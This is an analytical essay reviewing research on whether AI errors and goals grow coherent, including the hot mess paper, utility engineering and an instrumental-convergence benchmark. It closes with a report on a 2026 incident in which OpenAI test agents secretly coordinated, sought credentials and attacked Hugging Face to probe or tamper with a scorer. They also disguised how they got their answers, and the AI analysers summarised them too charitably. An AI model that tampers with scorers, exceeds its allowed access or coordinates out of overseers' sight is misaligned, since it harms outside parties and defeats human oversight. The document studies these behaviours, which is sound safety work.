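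Hägele and colleagues used this kind of calculation for SWE-bench, where agents fix software problems and unit tests check the result. They also used it for multiple-choice questions from GPQA (science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and for a set of questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would choose to avoid being switched off. For multiple-choice questions, the main version of their measure used KL divergence instead of squared distance, and other versions gave similar patterns.

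The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all using reasoning. Each model usually answered each question at least 30 times, with a different random seed each time. For GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt also changed each time. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

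Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Models also reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were much less consistent, although both groups were about equally accurate.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why longer reasoning goes with less consistent answers. A short, plausible argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer one can support more of them. The pattern would then reflect the questions and reveal little about the models. Indecision could also cause the longer reasoning, if a model writes more on the attempts in which it is undecided. One of Hägele and colleagues' results partly supports this reading. When they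 gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself made models inconsistent, a larger budget should have raised it.

The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and grouped the questions by how much reasoning the largest model used. Bigger models made fewer errors in every group, and on the easiest questions their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error.

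In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. He accuses the hot mess paper's abstract of selective emphasis because it highlights the settings in which larger models were less coherent. In a later version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". That description is fairer, and it counts against expecting larger models always to become more coherent or always to become less so.

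### Transformers trained to imitate an optimiser

Answering a quiz question involves little pursuit of a goal, so Hägele and colleagues also built a task in which a model has to move toward one. They trained transformers of several sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b).

The lowest point is at b, and the matrix A determines the shape of the slopes around it. The slopes are much steeper in some directions than in others, like those of a long, narrow valley. The program always takes a step of fixed length in the steepest downhill direction.

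Each training example paired a position with the program's next step, both written as strings of digits, and the transformer learned to predict the digits one at a time. In the test, it took its own steps, each starting where the previous one ended. Bias measured how far from the lowest point its path ended, and variance measured how much that varied.

Larger transformers did better overall, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. They learned where the lowest point was before they learned to reach it reliably. Error-incoherence also rose with every step along the path. The smaller transformers eventually lost the route and stopped making progress, which limited their variance.

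One reader takes this as evidence that models learn the right target before they become reliable optimisers. RobertM objects that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability. His objection seems right, because a transformer that gets stuck halfway down the valley is not aiming for that point. The models also learned only by imitation, and reward training might have made them more reliable by giving them practice at recovering from mistakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about text prediction than about current agents.

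Averaging repeated answers reduces only the inconsistent part of a model's error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaged them in groups of up to 32, and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. For the second model in the table, averaging five attempts would cut variance from 0.25 to 0.05 and error-incoherence from 50% to about 17%. A system that can combine answers before it acts can therefore be much more consistent than the model it uses.

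### What follows from inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system consistently pursuing a goal that nobody trained into it. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

The table shows one weakness in this inference. For a single pass-or-fail check, error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which is just p, the success rate. A model that gets better at every check therefore has a higher share of inconsistent error, even as its variance falls. This makes the share a poor guide to how reliably a model pursues its task. It can't explain why the share rises with longer reasoning, though, because harder tasks have lower success rates, which would tend to lower the share.

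RobertM makes a similar point with the example of a model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is inconsistent, and he asks why that should reassure anyone. A member of the research team replied that this would be a better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would differ between copies and over time. The reply is reasonable about the model's mistakes, but such a model almost always does what its training rewarded, so its safety depends mostly on whether the training rewarded the right thing.

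Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two kinds, the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe that the objectives in their own tasks matched their intentions. Where an objective doesn't match, they expect the second kind of bias to dominate as capability grows and the other errors shrink. They therefore think their results make reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way, a relatively greater concern.

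A model that behaves well in tests but differently elsewhere poses another difficulty. The research team replied that the errors of such a model would count as bias, because they would consistently produce an outcome people don't want. That is true only if the test includes the situations in which the model misbehaves. Otherwise, as RobertM notes, its few errors could look harmless and inconsistent.

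A model's behaviour can also vary while it pursues a consistent goal. One reader pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so a perfect player would vary from game to game. For the open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues converted the answers into numerical representations and measured how much these differed. The measured difference can therefore reflect wording even when the answers favour the same action.

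Most of the tasks were also short. A model that gives different answers to a chemistry question has not drifted from a goal, at least in the sense that matters for an agent working for several days. SWE-bench is closer to that kind of work, but its tests check only the final code. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

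The research team accepted part of the criticism. In one reply, a member said that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more exact term "cross-sample error-consistency". The member also conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The abstract on Hägele and colleagues' conference page uses "incoherence", while a revised version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". The narrower name does not change the main finding that the longer a model works on a problem, the less its failures resemble one another.

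### Preferences that fit a single ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report a trend that seems to favour the opposite expectation. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so that a habit of choosing the first option would count as indifference.

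Researchers looked for complete and transitive preferences in the models. Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the model either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A dispatcher without transitive preferences might rather have a package at the depot than the warehouse, at the warehouse than the harbour, and at the harbour than the depot. She could pay for three transfers, considering each an improvement, and end up with the package where it started. Someone whose preferences are both complete and transitive acts as if each outcome had a utility and they preferred outcomes with higher utility.

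More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three events formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random.

To allow for varying answers, Mazeika and colleagues gave each event a utility with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

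P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model chooses x about 76% of the time. Utilities of this kind fitted the answers of larger models better, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

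This finding doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues' results, which concern whether a model's separate attempts agree when it gets something wrong. Mazeika and colleagues studied whether a model's average choices fit together. As the 76% example shows, a model could have a perfectly transitive ranking on average and still choose the lower-ranked event in about a quarter of its answers. Mazeika and colleagues fitted their utilities to combined answers, which removes some of the variation that error-incoherence measures. They also asked about preferences, which have no correct answer and so no bias to calculate.

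A consistent ranking is weak evidence of a goal. Models are trained on a great deal of text about what people like, so a better predictor of human opinion would give more consistent answers even if it had no preferences of its own. On the simulator account, the ranking could belong to the assistant character the model plays. Mazeika and colleagues also measured only stated preferences, which don't show how much of its ability an agent would use to bring about the events it ranks highly. Everitt and colleagues came closer to measuring that.

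If a ranking reflects a lasting value, it should also stay the same when the wording changes. Swapping the two options controls for their order, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold if the question described the events differently or asked what the model would do about them. Sohl-Dickstein noticed in 2023 that language models' unexpected behaviour often depended on minor details of phrasing, although he didn't measure this. A stricter test would fit utilities to one set of wordings and use them to predict the model's choices, and preferably its actions, under another.

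### Instrumental goals, with and without prompting

Pursuing a requested goal consistently is mostly welcome. The greater worry is that a capable system might adopt aims that nobody requested because they help with almost any task. For example, a delivery agent can't deliver anything if someone switches it off, and it can deliver more if it controls more trucks. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different final goals would share them.

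InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, has 76 written scenarios that tempt a model toward instrumental behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself, gaining extra access and deceiving people. Hoscilowicz (2026) used it in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* to test how much a short addition to the prompt changes a model's answers. One addition told the model to prioritise completing its objective without interruption and to preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be open and comply with human overrides, and forbade behaviour such as deception and resisting shutdown. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer endorsed or carried out instrumental behaviour.

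| Qwen3 model | Instrumental behaviour, encouraged | Instrumental behaviour, discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, pretrained only | 66% | 24% |
| 4B, trained to follow instructions | 72% | 4% |
| 4B, reasoning | 82% | 10% |
| 30B, pretrained only | 60% | 25% |
| 30B, trained to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |
| 30B, reasoning | 73% | 4% |

These are rates of prompted behaviour. The table has no baseline with neither addition, so the gap could come mostly from the first addition encouraging instrumental behaviour or mostly from the second suppressing it. Even that baseline would not show what a model does in ordinary use, because the scenarios are designed to produce the behaviour.

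Hoscilowicz notes that the larger trained models showed less instrumental behaviour than the smaller ones under the discouraging prompt, but the evidence is thin. The percentages for the trained models correspond to 71 answers, so the larger instruction-following model gave two instrumental answers and the smaller gave three. The 30B models also refused to answer about 20% of the time under this prompt, compared with 6% or less for the 4B models, and refusals don't count as instrumental behaviour. Under the encouraging prompt, the larger model scored higher in one of the two trained pairs and lower in the other.

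The effect of the prompts is much better supported. In the models trained to follow instructions, a few sentences in the prompt changed the rate by 68 to 79 percentage points. Hoscilowicz takes this as evidence against stable internal goals. It is good evidence that these models do not pursue self-preservation or extra access regardless of the prompt. But a model with a stable disposition to try to do whatever its prompt asked would give the same results. The pretrained models responded less to the prompts, which suggests that later training made the models more consistent at following the goal in the prompt.

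The test also took only one written answer per scenario from each model, with no random variation, so the results don't show how consistent a model would be over repeated attempts. The models also didn't have to keep working on an aim after the first step failed.

### Agents that attacked Hugging Face for a better score

In July 2026, agents running inside OpenAI showed such persistence outside a written scenario. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit known software weaknesses, and some of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the period up to 13 July, using about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

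OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI described as "highly persistent", and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of this was part of the agents' instructions. Each agent was told to exploit one specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. But the designers of the test estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack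 was to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

#### Persistence toward a pass mark

The agents kept pursuing a passing score for days, through many failures. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they kept working because they had read about the test and believed that a second check would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not used that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Most of the work that followed, including the attack, was based on this mistaken belief but made sense given it, much as the maze model's wrong moves sometimes made sense in the maze it represented.

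The agents also divided the work and adjusted it to new information. One agent passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget, and the second agent then assigned work to many others. Another agent planned an experiment on the scorer but cancelled it after estimating that the experiment was more likely to ruin the agent's own result than to improve it. Some of the agents sought credentials and shared computing resources to help achieve these ends. No user requested this instrumental behaviour, although once the agents were in contact, many of them were following requests from other agents.

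Hägele and colleagues' results suggest that a long task is less likely to produce a consistent failure like this one. The incident doesn't refute them, because people investigated it for being large and coordinated, and nobody investigates an agent that becomes incoherent on the third day. The 700 agents also weren't independent attempts at the same task. They read one another's messages, which can spread a plan and correct individual mistakes, so their agreement partly reflects their contact. However, agents set up at least two message boards, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first, which suggests that the agents shared a tendency before they were in contact.

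The incident fits the outcome-training view's prediction that reward training makes models pursue high scores more consistently, including by taking shortcuts, and it would also fit Hägele and colleagues' warning about reward hacking. But METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it does not directly support either explanation.

#### Limits of the evidence on lasting goals

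Each agent received its goal with its task, and nothing in the report shows that the goal remained after the agent's run ended. The project lasted longer than any single run because agents left notes for others. A new agent could read them and continue the work even if the model's weights contained no lasting goal of attacking anyone.

Some behaviour doesn't fit the description of an agent maximising its own score. A few agents ran experiments that put their own results at risk and could benefit only the other agents. One called this "altruistic" in its reasoning. These agents may have adopted a wider goal, but an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and METR didn't investigate whether that training explains the behaviour.

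Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to disguise how they had obtained their answers. This finding needs caution because the investigators had more text than they could read in their six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading, and warns that their summaries may be too charitable.

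The report also doesn't cover whether similar incidents form a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An experiment could distinguish persistence on one task from a lasting goal. Researchers would give fresh copies of the model, without access to earlier notes, solvable tasks, impossible tasks and tasks with no score, then check which copies sought extra access or tried to influence a scorer. If only the copies with impossible, scored tasks did so, the behaviour would depend on the situation. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI has since deactivated it and closed it to research.
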